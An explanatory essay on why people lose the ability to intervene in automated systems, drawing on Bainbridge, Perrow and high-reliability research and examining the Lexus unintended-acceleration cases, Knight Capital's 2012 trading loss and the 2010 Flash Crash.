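# Why people lose the ability to intervene in automated systems: competition, complexity and cascading failure

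## What a person needs in order to stop an automated system

Intervention means that a person corrects, overrides or stops an automated system in time to change the outcome. A driver does this by tapping the brake to switch off cruise control, and a pilot by disconnecting the autopilot. Firms, armies and public bodies now leave many decisions to automated systems, from trading shares to balancing power grids, and most of these systems give people some way to intervene. But people cannot always use it, as some Lexus owners found.

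In 2007 the US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), investigated reports of Lexus ES 350 cars accelerating against the driver's wishes. The cause was a loose rubber floor mat, which could slide forward and trap the accelerator pedal at full throttle. The driver could still brake, switch off the engine or shift into neutral, and all three methods stopped the car in the tests that NHTSA's *2007 Lexus ES-350 Unintended Acceleration* describes. But with the throttle open, the engine could not replenish the vacuum that assists the brakes, so braking to a stop took more than 150 pounds of force on the pedal (30 is normal) and more than 1,000 feet of road (under 200 is normal). To switch off the engine, the driver had to hold the engine button down for three seconds, which the owner's manual did not mention. Shifting into neutral disconnected the engine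 from the wheels, but many owners complained that neutral's place on the shift pattern was not obvious.

In July 2007 a driver reportedly travelled at over 100 mph for about eight miles on a California interstate before hitting two other vehicles and killing an occupant of one, according to NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2007). The agency's later file on the car covers an August 2009 crash near San Diego that killed four people. The driver was a highway patrol officer with 19 years' service and training in high-speed driving. The Los Angeles Times' *Toyota's runaway-car worries may not stop at floor mats* pointed out that, at his speed, the car would have covered 528 feet during the three-second hold.

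To stop an automated system, a person must notice the fault, understand it, have enough time, have the authority to act, have a control that works, and be able to accept the consequences of stopping. If any of these six conditions is missing, the others are not much help. The Lexus drivers noticed the fault at once, and nobody questioned their authority. They lacked time, a control that worked at the strength and speed they could manage, and some understanding of the car. Several pumped the brake, a natural reaction, and each press used up more of the remaining brake assistance.

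The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) that automatic control can hide a fault from the person who is supposed to notice it. The controller keeps compensating for a drifting temperature or pressure, so the reading looks steady until the drift is beyond correction. A person may also have authority only on paper, like an employee whose job is to sign off results that a superior expects to go through. Stopping the system can also be dangerous. A factory can often just shut down, but a pilot who switches off an aircraft's automation in the air has to take over and stabilise it. Stopping can also be expensive, or damage the career of whoever did it unnecessarily. Lock-in is the state in which reversing the decision to automate has become too expensive or too dangerous to attempt.

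### Approving, watching and reviewing

Human oversight means arrangements that let people watch an automated system and intervene in it. These differ mainly in when the person gets involved. A person can approve each action before it takes effect (a human in the loop), watch the system run and keep a veto (a human on the loop), or review its decisions afterwards. In *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, Manheim and Homewood (2025) criticize regulations, including the EU's AI Act, for requiring human oversight without making clear what it consists of. They use "control" only for measures that prevent a failure before or while the system runs, and point out that oversight prevents nothing unless it leads to some control.

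Requiring approval makes the machine wait, which gives the person time but slows the system. It protects people only if refusal is a real possibility. Manheim and Homewood observe that some systems include a human as a formality, and their designers never planned for anyone to exercise judgement.

A machine subject to a veto acts without waiting for approval, so a veto works only if a person has time to notice a problem and react before the harm occurs. No one could supervise a car's fuel injectors this way, because they work too fast. The person must also understand what the machine is doing. A person can watch a language model change the code of a large program, but even the program's own developers often do not understand what such changes will do, so Manheim and Homewood do not consider watching in real time to be meaningful oversight. Automatic tests can catch some of the errors.

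Review afterwards suits mistakes that someone can undo. A bank that spots a fraudulent payment in time can reverse it. When a mistake cannot be undone, review can still prevent a repeat and give managers a reason to be careful, but only if reviewers can find the failure.

Any of these arrangements can also lapse without anyone deciding to end it. Manheim and Homewood give the example of a self-driving car that pulls over and awaits instructions when something goes wrong. The design depends on someone being there to notice that the car has stopped. If the operator later uses the car to deliver parcels, there may no longer be anyone there to notice.

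People also tend to accept a machine's output even when other evidence contradicts it, which is called automation bias. *Towards a Theory on Process Automation Effects* (Vu, Haase and colleagues, 2025) reviews 52 papers on how people work with automation. It reports that people often do not examine the data thoroughly, and that higher levels of automation reduce their workload but make them less aware of the situation and more likely to miss a failure. In one laboratory experiment, however, people who felt outclassed by the machine intervened more often than they needed to, apparently because they wanted to contribute. Much of this research concerns hand-and-eye tasks, often in emergencies, and Vu and colleagues are cautious about applying it to office work. Studies of people who supervise AI are more relevant there.

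### Competition: a game between two firms

The usual explanations for why an organisation lets the six conditions slip are that organisations that slow down to check lose out to competitors, that systems become too complex to correct safely, and that tightly linked automation turns a small fault into a large collapse. The effect of competition is the easiest of these to express in numbers.

Suppose two firms sell the same service. Each uses a program to make decisions and has employees review them before they take effect. Review costs money and slows the service. The figures below are invented and represent yearly profit in millions.

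| | Firm B reviews | Firm B drops review |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Firm A reviews | A earns 5, B earns 5 | A earns 2, B earns 7 |
| Firm A drops review | A earns 7, B earns 2 | A earns 4, B earns 4 |

Firm A's manager does not know whether B will keep review, but A earns 2 more by dropping its own either way. If B keeps review, A earns 7 by dropping it and 5 by keeping it. If B drops review, A earns 4 by dropping it too and 2 by keeping it. B's manager reasons the same way, so both firms drop review and earn 4 each, although each would have earned 5 if both had kept it. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Neither manager has made a mistake, and replacing them with more conscientious people would not help much unless the new managers were willing to earn 2.

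Dropping review gains a firm exactly 2 whatever its rival does, so any penalty above 2 makes reviewing the better choice. With a penalty of 3, a firm that drops review earns 4 instead of 5 if its rival reviews, and 1 instead of 2 if its rival doesn't. Both firms then review and earn 5, and neither ever pays the penalty. The penalty must be larger if some offenders escape it. If inspectors catch only one in four, it must exceed 8.

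The table so far leaves out accidents. Suppose a firm without review has a one-in-ten chance each year of a failure that costs 30, an average of 3 a year. If the firm that caused the failure bears that cost, dropping review earns it 4 instead of 5 when its rival keeps review, and 1 instead of 2 when its rival drops it, so the firm keeps its reviewers even without a regulator. If customers or bystanders bear the cost, the firm's payoffs don't change and the dilemma remains. Even a firm that is liable for the failure may drop review. If it would go bankrupt after losing 15, it can't lose more than that, so its average loss is only 1.5 a year and it drops review. A manager who wrongly puts the chance of failure at one in twenty also calculates an average loss of 1.5 and makes the same choice.

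The one-round game also leaves out the fact that firms compete year after year. A firm that drops review gains 2 at first, then loses 1 every year once its rival follows. A patient firm might keep review for that reason, as long as each firm can tell whether the other is still reviewing, which is often hard from outside.

In *Accidents, Normal*, an encyclopedia article, the sociologist Charles Perrow describes a real case of a company's risk-taking harming other people. A large reinsurance company found that it made more by moving premiums between currencies than by judging risks well. It enlarged its trading staff, cut the number of property inspectors and insured riskier properties to bring in more premiums. Losses rose, but the currency gains more than covered them, and the public suffered the extra fires and explosions. Perrow calls this the "socialization of risk". He does not name the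 company, so the story is more useful as an illustration than as evidence of how common the pattern is. He also thinks that global competition and deregulation are producing more small failures in many industries. His example is petrochemical plants that give the most dangerous maintenance to poorly trained contractors, though he says only that this is "apparently" why accidents have risen.

### Accidents that nobody can design out

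Perrow keeps these pressures separate from his main theory. He writes that in the purest kind of accident, no one is rushing and no one does anything seriously wrong. The theory, set out in *Normal Accidents* (1984), classifies systems along two dimensions.

Interactive complexity means that parts affect each other in ways designers and operators did not foresee and cannot quickly see. A chemical plant that uses waste heat from one stage to warm another has a lot of it. An assembly line has little, because a failure in the middle affects the far end in predictable ways. Tight coupling means that parts are linked so closely that a failure in one reaches the next before anyone can act. The steps have a fixed order and cannot be delayed, and there is little slack. Tight coupling allows a cascade, in which each failure causes the next, as when power lines overload and disconnect one after another.

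Complexity and tight coupling do not always occur together. A dam is tightly coupled but simple, so when it fails, people understand what is happening but may still be unable to stop it. A university is complex but loosely coupled, so it can find a substitute for an absent teacher or reverse a mistaken decision. Perrow worries about systems with both properties, because their complexity keeps operators from understanding what is happening and their tight coupling leaves too little time to respond. He includes nuclear plants, aircraft and space missions in this group.

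Perrow's model case is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. Four things failed, three that had failed before and a newly installed safety device. Operators could easily have handled any one of these failures alone. Together, the failures produced readings that were correct but misleading, and the operators followed their training and cut back the high-pressure injection, which made matters worse. Over half the core melted. According to Perrow, a person who arrived about two hours into the accident and saw it with fresh eyes prevented the rest from melting.

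Perrow calls such an accident "normal" because it is inherent in the system, however rare it is. No system is perfect, so small failures keep happening. In a complex system, some of them will eventually combine in a way that nobody planned for, and in a tightly coupled one, the effects spread before anyone has worked out what is happening. Adding safeguards does not remove the problem, because each is one more part that can fail and interact with the others. Fast, tightly coupled processes also need decisions from the top, where people can see the whole system, while puzzling interactions need decisions from the operators closest to them. Perrow doubts that an organisation can do both at once. He concludes that society should abandon some systems with great potential for catastrophe, scale them back, or redesign them to be simpler and more loosely coupled.

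The theory is easy to apply more broadly than Perrow does. He says designers, managers and workers made large, avoidable mistakes in the Bhopal, Chernobyl, Challenger shuttle and Exxon Valdez disasters, so he does not count them as system accidents.

Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts, a group at Berkeley, looked for counterexamples to Perrow's argument. For *The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization* (1987), they spent time aboard US Navy aircraft carriers, where crews launch and land jets within feet of fuel and live bombs. Nearly the whole crew turns over every forty months or so, and many of the sailors are about twenty. Operations mostly go safely, contrary to what Perrow's reasoning would predict. The researchers credit constant retraining, long-serving petty officers who move from ship to ship, and a rule about stopping. Even the lowest-ranked sailor on the flight deck has the authority,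 and the obligation, to suspend flight operations at once without asking a superior. Superiors may criticise the decision later, but they do not punish a sailor for being wrong and often publicly congratulate one for being right. Sailors therefore have both the authority to stop operations and little to fear from using it. This safety also depends on continued preparation. When the Navy cut one carrier's preparation period by two weeks to save money, the researchers saw the risks to crew and equipment increase.

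The accident record partly supports them. The US Navy lost 776 aircraft in 1954 and seven in 2015, according to Flight Safety Australia's *Safety in mind*. Some of that decline must be due to new landing equipment and better aircraft rather than to organisation. The sample is also narrow. *Organizing for Reliability* cautions that the original studies covered subunits, such as flight operations, which may not represent the larger organisations around them.

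Leveson, Dulac and colleagues (2009) criticize both camps in *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*. They argue that Perrow never defined complexity and coupling precisely enough to measure them, and that he rated whole industries even though designs within an industry differ. As a result, his chart predicts danger poorly. It puts nuclear weapons in the most dangerous corner, though none had ever detonated by accident, and ranks mining fairly low, though it has always been dangerous. Perrow admitted in a footnote that he may have judged how tightly coupled a system was by how often it had accidents. If so, his theory partly assumes what it sets out to show.

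But the Berkeley group's examples have the same weakness, because the systems these organisations run safely may not be tightly coupled. Leveson and colleagues say air traffic control is safe because its designers made it loosely coupled, by dividing the sky into sectors with limited handovers between them and keeping aircraft far enough apart for a controller to correct a mistake before it matters. Aircraft carriers in peacetime can delay or divert an aircraft.

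This criticism seems right. Perrow's two dimensions are still useful for questioning a particular design, but the criticism undercuts his claim that accidents are inevitable. Engineers usually have some say over how complex and how tightly coupled a system will be. They sometimes pass over the safer design because simple, loosely coupled systems tend to be less efficient. Perrow notes this about Canadian reactors, which are reportedly more forgiving than American ones but produce power less efficiently. A firm deciding how much slack to build in therefore faces the same choice as in the two-firm game, with slack in place of review.

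### The person who has to take over

Even a well-designed machine that rarely fails needs someone to take over when it does. Bainbridge pointed out the irony that designers automate because they think the operator is unreliable, then leave the operator the tasks they could not work out how to automate. In practice, these tasks are watching the machine and stepping in when it fails.

Even a highly motivated person cannot effectively monitor a display for more than about half an hour when very little happens on it. An alarm therefore has to do the monitoring, and someone then has to notice when the alarm is broken. Making operators keep a log does not solve this, because people can write down numbers without taking them in. A deeper problem is that operators cannot check the computer's decisions as it makes them, because it is used precisely where it decides faster and more accurately than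 they do. Bainbridge calls monitoring such a system an "impossible task".

People become worse at taking over from a machine through deskilling, the loss of a skill they no longer practise because the machine does the work. An experienced operator can bring a process to a new setting in a few smooth adjustments. After months of only watching, the same person may overshoot back and forth, and then cannot tell whether the plant is misbehaving or their own control is at fault. Their knowledge of the plant also fades, as does their feel for what it is doing at the moment. Operators who ran plants by hand would come in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get that feel. A takeover usually means that something unusual has gone wrong, so it requires more skill than normal running. Better machines need fewer takeovers, so people get less practice. Bainbridge also worried that the former manual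 operators who watched the first automated plants would be succeeded by people who had never learned those skills.

Her short paper relies on a handful of earlier studies, mostly of industrial plants, so it doesn't measure how fast skills fade or how many accidents follow. It reports that managers at one automated plant had to stay through the night shift because otherwise the operators switched the process to manual.

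Bainbridge's remedies all cost money. Operators can run the process by hand for part of each shift or practise on a simulator, and she suspected that the most successful systems, which rarely need anyone to intervene, might need the most spending on training. A firm can save that money for years without visible harm, and its competitors can see the saving. She thought that failures which unfold within seconds and without warning need a reliable automatic response, because even up-to-date knowledge of the plant's state would not help the operator. If engineers could not provide that response and the consequences of failure were unacceptable, she thought they should not build the process. When failures are somewhat slower, operators may be able to gain time with well-drilled manual responses, which take frequent practice on a realistic simulator. Simulators can reproduce only faults that somebody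 has already thought of, so for other faults she recommended teaching operators general strategies and giving them practice at solving problems.

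## Knight Capital, 2012: a firm that could not stop its own trading software

Knight Capital was a US stockbroker that handled about ten percent of trading in listed American shares in 2011 and 2012. On the morning of 1 August 2012, its software sent millions of unintended orders to the market over about 45 minutes, and the firm lost more than $460 million. Bainbridge thought that failures this fast needed a reliable automatic response, but Knight depended on its staff to find the fault and stop it.

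The main account of that morning is *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US stock markets. Knight agreed to the order without admitting or denying the findings. The order deals with the rules Knight broke, so it is detailed about the software and missing controls but gives little idea of what the engineers were thinking.

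### Old code and a reused flag

Knight sent orders to the exchanges through a router called SMARS, which ran on eight servers. A customer's order reached SMARS as a "parent" order, and SMARS sent out one or more smaller "child" orders to fill it. SMARS used to have a function called Power Peg, which also sent child orders. A counter added up the shares traded so that Power Peg would stop when the parent order was filled.

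Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left the code on the servers, where an order with a certain flag (a yes-or-no setting) could still start it. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to an earlier point in the SMARS code so that another application could use it. This left Power Peg without a working counter, so if it were started, it would keep sending child orders after the parent order was complete. Knight did not retest Power Peg after the change, and the fault had no effect for seven years.

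In July 2012 Knight prepared new SMARS code so that its customers could take part in a New York Stock Exchange (NYSE) programme. Knight intended the new code to replace Power Peg and reused Power Peg's old flag to start it, so the flag would still start Power Peg on any server without the new code. From 27 July Knight installed the code on a few servers at a time, and a technician missed one of the eight. Knight had no written procedure requiring a second technician to check the installation, and nobody noticed the missing code.

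The accident required all of these steps. If Knight had used a new flag, the eighth server would probably just have failed to offer the new function, and if the counter had still been in place, Power Peg would have stopped after filling each order. This is interactive complexity on a small scale, since whoever moved the counter in 2005 could hardly have foreseen that someone would reuse the flag in 2012.

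### Four weeks from approval to launch

The NYSE programme was meant to win ordinary investors' orders from dealers who filled them away from the exchanges. The SEC approved it in *Self-Regulatory Organizations; New York Stock Exchange LLC; NYSE Amex LLC* (2012), citing a review of eight retail brokers who sent nearly all their customers' market orders to such dealers. Knight also filled some customer orders internally, so it had a commercial interest in the outcome. InvestmentNews' *SEC approves NYSE's program to lure orders from individuals* (2012) described the approval as a setback for the firms that kept this business for themselves.

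The programme started on 1 August, 29 days after its approval on 3 July, so firms may have been under some deadline pressure. However, the NYSE's *Technical Changes in Support of Retail Order Program* (2012), a notice sent to member firms on 17 July, refers to specifications dated 26 January, so firms could have started work six months before the launch. They would have risked building for a programme that never opened, because in February the SEC (2012) was still considering whether to reject it.

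The regulator didn't impose the date either. The proposal let the exchange start the programme up to 90 days after approval, so it could have waited until about the beginning of October. Taking part was optional. Knight's general counsel had written to the SEC in November 2011 to question whether the normal timetable was long enough to study the proposal. The letter also warned of technical and capacity problems from the larger number of possible prices, not from hurried software changes.

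So Knight had little time for final preparations and a commercial reason to be ready on the first day. But this does not show that anyone skipped a check to save time, and checking eight servers would not have taken long. The SEC does not name the deadline as a cause, and the worst gaps were much older than the programme.

### The morning of 1 August

At about 8:01, an internal system at Knight began sending e-mails about orders for pre-market trading. The e-mails mentioned SMARS and gave the error as "Power Peg disabled". A group of Knight's staff received 97 of them before the market opened at 9:30. Knight had not designed the e-mails as alerts, and staff generally did not review them. Somebody could have used that hour and a half to trace the fault before it cost the firm much.

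When the market opened, seven servers handled the new programme's orders correctly. The eighth started Power Peg, which sent child orders in rapid sequence without stopping. Another part of Knight's system recorded that the customers' orders were complete, but this information did not reach SMARS.

People noticed the problem quickly this time. Senior staff saw large holdings building up at the opening, and NYSE floor officials warned Knight that it was the source of the unusual trades, according to INSEAD Knowledge's *Knight Capital Group*. But they could not tell from the trades why the software was making them, so Knight's technology team searched for the cause while SMARS remained connected to the market.

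In one attempt to fix the problem, the team removed the new code from the seven servers that had it. This made things worse, because incoming orders still carried the flag, and without the new code the flag started Power Peg on those servers too. If orders were spread evenly over the eight servers, the share going to Power Peg rose from one-eighth to 100%.

Going back to the old version was still a reasonable guess. Trouble had followed a software change, and many engineers would respond by returning to the last version that worked, as the engineer John Allspaw argues in Kitchen Soap's *Counterfactual Thinking, Rules, and The Knight Capital Accident* (2013). But the old version had worked only because no orders carried the flag, and going back did not remove the flag from incoming orders. Shutting down the eighth server at the start would have been a better correction, but the team would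 have had to know that this server differed from the others. Disconnecting SMARS from the market would have stopped the orders whatever the cause.

By the time the orders stopped, Power Peg had processed 212 customer orders, which produced an average of about 19,000 trades each. The figures below are the totals divided by 45 minutes.

| | Total | Average per minute | Average per second |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
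| Trades | over 4 million | about 89,000 | about 1,500 |
| Shares | over 397 million | about 8.8 million | about 147,000 |
| Loss | over $460 million | about $10.2 million | about $170,000 |

The loss figures need more caution than the others. In *Preventing Crashes*, Clearfield, Tilcsik and Berman also give a rate of $10 million a minute, but they explain that Knight lost the money when it sold shares it had not meant to buy. Knight held about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares in 80 companies. In another 74, it had sold about $3.15 billion more than it had bought and would have to buy shares back. Its own trading had moved prices, and a firm that pushes a price up by buying will usually sell for less than it paid. In 37 of the stocks, the price moved by more than ten percent while Knight accounted for over half the trading.

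The final loss therefore depended partly on the prices Knight got when it closed these positions. A week after the accident, *In Knight Capital fiasco, a flurry of rule changes* (Gandel, 2012) still gave the loss as $440 million. Stopping ten minutes earlier would surely have saved a lot of money, but multiplying ten minutes by $10.2 million a minute does not show how much.

### Why nobody disconnected the router in time

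The unwanted trades collected in what Knight called the 33 Account. This account held several kinds of positions, including trades that Knight's systems could not match to an unfilled order, so staff could not quickly tell where the unwanted trades were coming from. Knight had set a $2 million limit on the account. The unwanted positions totaled about $6.65 billion, and if they built up evenly, the account passed its limit in less than a second.

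Passing the limit had no effect on SMARS, because Knight had not connected the limit to anything that could block orders. The firm's main tool for monitoring risk, PMON, displayed positions only after the trades were made. It sent no automatic alerts and did not display the limits, so the person watching had to know them. It also fell behind and gave inaccurate reports when trading was heavy, and trading was very heavy on 1 August.

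Knight was able to stop the orders, and eventually did. According to the SEC, its technology staff needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system, but had none. Unlike sailors on the Navy's aircraft carriers, an engineer at Knight could not rely on a rule about stopping. Disconnecting the system would also have cut off customers because of a problem that nobody yet understood. SMARS alone usually handled at least one percent of all US share trading.

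Allspaw (2019) calls accepting the losses from stopping a "sacrifice decision", and contrasts Knight with the NYSE, which chose to halt trading in 2015. The SEC's order does not record whether anyone at Knight considered disconnecting SMARS early and rejected it as too costly. Of the six conditions for intervention, understanding and time were clearly missing, and authority was at best unclear.

### What the market access rule already required

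Knight was already legally required to have an automatic limit. In November 2010 the SEC had adopted Rule 15c3-5, the market access rule, for brokers that trade directly on an exchange or let customers do so through them. It requires controls that block an order before it reaches the market if the order would take the firm or a customer past a preset credit or capital limit, or if it appears to be a mistake, such as a duplicate. The rule ended "naked" access, in which customers' orders reached an exchange without these checks. Brokers must also review their controls every year, and the chief executive must certify that the controls comply with the rule.

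The SEC's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers with Market Access* (2010), which introduced the rule, gives the example of a runaway trading program that sends 1,000 orders a second, each for 300 shares at $20. Nobody notices for two minutes, and by then the program has sent 120,000 orders worth $720 million. The SEC gave this as a reason for checking orders automatically before they leave the firm.

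Most of the rule applied from 14 July 2011. FindKnowDo's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers with Market Access* (2011) reported that the SEC had postponed the part on capital limits until 30 November. The whole rule was therefore in force for share trading eight months before Knight's accident.

Knight had reviewed its controls and concluded that it complied with the rule. Its staff had mostly listed the existing controls and confirmed that they worked, without asking what would happen if SMARS itself malfunctioned. Several controls checked for mistaken orders, but only before the orders reached SMARS, where the fault was. One control limited the price of an order, but it did not apply to opening-auction orders that arrived before the market opened, which included the 212. In March 2012 the chief executive signed a certificate which stated only that Knight had "processes" to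 comply. He did not notice this drafting error and believed that the firm complied.

Knight also had a warning in October 2011, when one of its trading desks used leftover test data to quote real prices and the firm lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight fixed that system and added an item to a checklist, but did not ask whether its other systems could send mistaken orders too.

The SEC fined Knight $12 million in October 2013 and described the case as its first enforcement action under the rule (SEC, 2013). The fine was small beside the trading loss, which had nearly bankrupted the firm. A group of investors rescued Knight, and it later merged with a competitor, Getco, according to Finextra's *Knight Capital reaches $12m SEC settlement over IT meltdown*. Some other traders got worse prices that morning and some got better ones, but Knight stood to bear such a large loss itself that it had a strong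 financial reason to install a limit. It looks more like the manager in the two-firm game who underestimates the chance of failure than like a firm that leaves others to pay for its risks.

### Whether simple controls would have prevented it

The SEC argues that a written procedure requiring "a simple double-check" of the installation could have revealed the missed server and prevented the accident. It makes similar arguments about monitoring the 97 e-mails and retesting Power Peg in 2005.

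Allspaw objects to this way of reasoning in a post on Kitchen Soap. He argues that listing what people failed to do does not explain why their actions made sense to them, and that the important failures are obvious only to someone who knows the outcome. Engineers everywhere ignore automated messages that turn out to be noise. The SEC's order does not explain why the technician believed that all eight servers had the new code, which anyone trying to prevent a repeat would want to know. Allspaw also doubts that reviews can guarantee safety. He cites Nancy Leveson, who told an SEC meeting that NASA was spending $100 million a year to maintain the space shuttle's software and that reviewers still found worrying gaps.

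A reader signing as "JC" replied that none of this excuses the missing limit, because the SEC had prescribed it years earlier. Allspaw answered that the rule is far from exact, and that ten trading firms would give ten different opinions of an "appropriate" limit.

Allspaw is right about the double-check. It might have caught this error, but it would have done nothing about the next one, and a second technician can overlook a server too. The case for the capital limit is much stronger. It does not require anyone to know what will go wrong, and the SEC had published its example of a runaway program before Knight's failure. The exact figure did not matter much here. A limit of $200 million, a hundred times the one Knight had set on the 33 Account, would have stopped the orders in about a minute and a half at the average pace. Knight also knew how to build an automatic cutoff, because one of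 its trading groups had strategies that shut down when they exceeded preset profit-and-loss limits.

This counts against the view, which Perrow's theory might suggest, that the whole accident was unavoidable. Knight probably could not have ruled out every odd combination of old code and new orders, but it could have kept the resulting loss small with an automatic circuit breaker on its own orders, which is much easier to build than faultless software. A circuit breaker can also fail, or block legitimate trades if its limit is too low, so a firm would have to test it and accept some interruptions.

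Better-prepared staff would have helped Knight, but perhaps not enough. In *Systemic failures and organizational risk management in algorithmic trading*, Min and Borch (2022) studied Tyler Capital, a London trading firm that takes unusual care over reliability. In February 2017 a ship's anchor cut both undersea cables the firm used to monitor its trading program in the United States. The program could still trade normally and had not lost money, but staff could no longer watch it closely enough. Following a prepared procedure, they tried a slower way of monitoring, judged it inadequate, and used a kill switch that cancels all of a firm's outstanding orders.

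This took them almost 30 minutes. Min and Borch think most firms would react much faster to a failure in the trading system itself. But they point out that Knight collapsed in only 45 minutes, and conclude that even a firm this careful may need extensive automatic controls.

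## The 2010 Flash Crash: trading programs that set each other off

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, US stock indices that were already down more than 4% on the day fell another 5 to 6% within minutes, then rose almost as quickly. The fall and recovery took little more than half an hour and became known as the Flash Crash. Faulty software caused Knight's loss two years later, but nobody has shown that any of the main trading programs involved in the Flash Crash malfunctioned.

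Staff of the SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates futures markets, investigated the crash together and released their report on 30 September 2010, according to the CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events*. The blog Can Turtles Fly reprinted most of the report's summary in *Flash Crash report released* (2010). The story starts with the E-mini, a futures contract whose value follows the S&P 500 index of large American companies. One contract was worth a little over $50,000. An investor who owns shares and fears that prices will fall can hedge by selling E-minis, because a gain on the contracts would offset the loss on the shares.

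### A program that sold faster as trading grew

Investors were worried that day about Greek government debt. By 2:30 pm New York time, the value of buy orders waiting in the E-mini market had fallen from nearly $6 billion in the early morning to $2.65 billion. At 2:32 a mutual fund company started a program to sell 75,000 contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, as a hedge. The joint report did not name the company, but officials identified it to the New York Times as Waddell & Reed. The company had said in May that it was one of perhaps 250 investors trading the contract that day and had not meant to disrupt the market (CNNMoney, 2010).

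The program aimed to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, without regard to price or time. Within the previous year, the same company had made a sale of at least this size using both manual trading and programs that took price and time into account. Selling the first 75,000 contracts took more than five hours on that occasion, compared with 20 minutes on 6 May.

Tying sales to volume is supposed to keep a large seller from swamping a quiet market, but the program's own sales can add to the volume and so lead it to sell more. Suppose, for illustration, that other traders exchange 10,000 contracts a minute whatever the program does, and that the program starts by selling 9% of that, or 900. If each contract it sells changes hands only once, its sales settle at about 990 a minute. If buyers resell at once, so that each contract changes hands ten times within the minute, its sales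 settle at 9,000 a minute. If each contract changes hands more than about eleven times (1 divided by 0.09), its sales keep growing without limit. Nobody has measured how often each contract changed hands on 6 May, but contracts did change hands very fast that day.

The first buyers probably included high-frequency traders, firms whose programs buy and sell quickly and hold very little at any time. They built up about 3,300 contracts, then sold about 2,000 of them between 2:41 and 2:44. In that time they traded nearly 140,000 contracts, and the price fell 3%. Then they began passing contracts to each other. In the 14 seconds from 2:45:13, they traded over 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their holdings.

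The sell program responded to this volume by selling faster, as if high volume meant the market could absorb more. But buy orders had fallen to about $58 million, less than 1% of the morning's level. Someone at the fund company could presumably have switched the program off. But the price had been falling steeply for only about four minutes, and stopping would have left the company only half hedged in the kind of market it wanted protection from.

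### The five-second pause

At 2:45:28 the Chicago Mercantile Exchange (CME), which runs the E-mini market, automatically paused trading for five seconds. A rule called Stop Logic triggered the pause to guard against a cascade of stop orders. A stop order becomes an order to sell once the price falls to a level the investor has chosen. When there are few buyers, each of these sales can push the price down far enough to trigger the next.

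*The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, explains how the rule works. The exchange's computer pauses the market if stop orders would otherwise move the price outside a set range. For the E-mini, the range was six index points either way, a little over half a percent at that day's prices. During the pause, traders can enter, change or cancel orders, but nothing trades. The exchange then restarts the market with an auction, as it does every morning.

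No person could have paused the market in time. The price fell 1.7% in the 15 seconds before the pause, and an official would have had to notice the drop, judge that no news justified it, and close one of the most important markets in the world. The rule did not depend on anyone understanding the cause, and it could block trades before they happened. It also stopped every program in the market at once, whereas each firm could switch off only its own.

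When trading resumed at 2:45:33, the price steadied and soon began to rise. The timing suggests that the pause was responsible, though one episode cannot prove it. The fund company's program went on to sell its remaining 40,000 or so contracts by 2:51, while the price was rising, so buyers must have come back. Few people can decide to buy during a five-second pause, so many of the new orders presumably came from other programs.

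### How the fall reached individual shares

By then the fall had spread. Some traders make money by buying whichever of two closely related investments is cheaper and selling the other. As the E-mini fell, they bought it and sold either shares or SPY, a fund that holds the shares in the S&P 500. SPY fell by more than 6%.

Many of the firms that normally stand ready to buy and sell shares had circuit breakers in their own software, the kind of control that Knight lacked. The sudden fall in prices triggered them, and these firms paused trading while staff assessed the situation, as the designers had intended. Staff had to work out whether the prices were data errors, how much they had already lost, and whether the exchanges would later cancel the trades. Some feared there had been a catastrophe they had not yet heard about.

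This was sensible for each firm, but firms did not buy while they assessed the situation. A significant number left the market altogether. Others switched to manual trading but could follow only some of their shares, because volume had risen nearly tenfold. Dealers who usually filled small investors' orders themselves sent those orders to the exchanges, where few buyers were left.

Some of these orders were filled at "stub quotes", prices far from the market price that dealers posted only because they had to quote something. Some shares sold for a penny and others for $100,000. Between 2:40 and 3:00, over 20,000 trades in more than 300 securities were made at prices at least 60% away from their 2:40 levels. Most prices were back to normal by about 3:00, once people had checked their data and resumed trading. After the market closed, the exchanges agreed to cancel the trades that were at least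 60% off, but an investor who had sold at half price presumably could not reverse the sale.

The CME's circuit breaker and the trading firms' own circuit breakers had opposite effects that afternoon. The CME's pause stopped buyers and sellers together for five seconds, while the firms' pauses removed buyers one firm at a time as sell orders kept arriving.

### Disputes over the cause

The CME Group defended the fund company in a statement the day after the joint report came out. It argued that the company's orders were legitimate and made up less than 5% of sales in the steepest three and a half minutes of the fall, and that more than half of them went through while prices were rising. The CME had an interest in defending the seller, since it ran the market and the seller was using it in a permitted way, but its figures are consistent with the joint report. A program that sells 9% of the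 previous minute's volume will have a smaller share of the current minute's if volume is growing, and only 4.5% if volume doubles.

But share of volume is a poor measure of the program's effect, because so much of the volume was fast traders reselling to each other. It is more useful to look at investors who were building up or reducing a position. Between 2:32 and 2:45, according to the joint report, the sellers among them sold over 80,000 contracts net and the buyers bought about 50,000, a gap of about 30,000. The program sold about 35,000, more than the whole gap, while other investors sold at least 45,000. Those investors would have behaved differently without the program, so the comparison doesn't settle how much it contributed, but it makes the program look much more important than the CME's 5% does.

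Kirilenko and colleagues studied the fast traders using records of every E-mini trade from 3 to 6 May, which identified the accounts on both sides. Among more than 15,000 accounts, they looked for those that traded heavily on the first three days but never held many contracts, and classed the 16 most active as high-frequency traders. They could then compare the same accounts before and during the crash. Together, the 16 never held more than about 4,000 contracts on any day, so they could not have absorbed a sale of 75,000. Their second-by-second buying and selling followed price changes in much the same way during the fall as on the days before.

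The fast traders therefore do not seem to have panicked or changed their methods. They resold quickly on 6 May, as they always did, and this had been harmless while there were enough other buyers. In an earlier version of the study, Kirilenko, Samadi and colleagues (2011) concluded that these firms did not trigger the crash but made it worse. The study is not fully independent of the joint report, since some of the researchers had worked for the CFTC and the report drew on their preliminary results.

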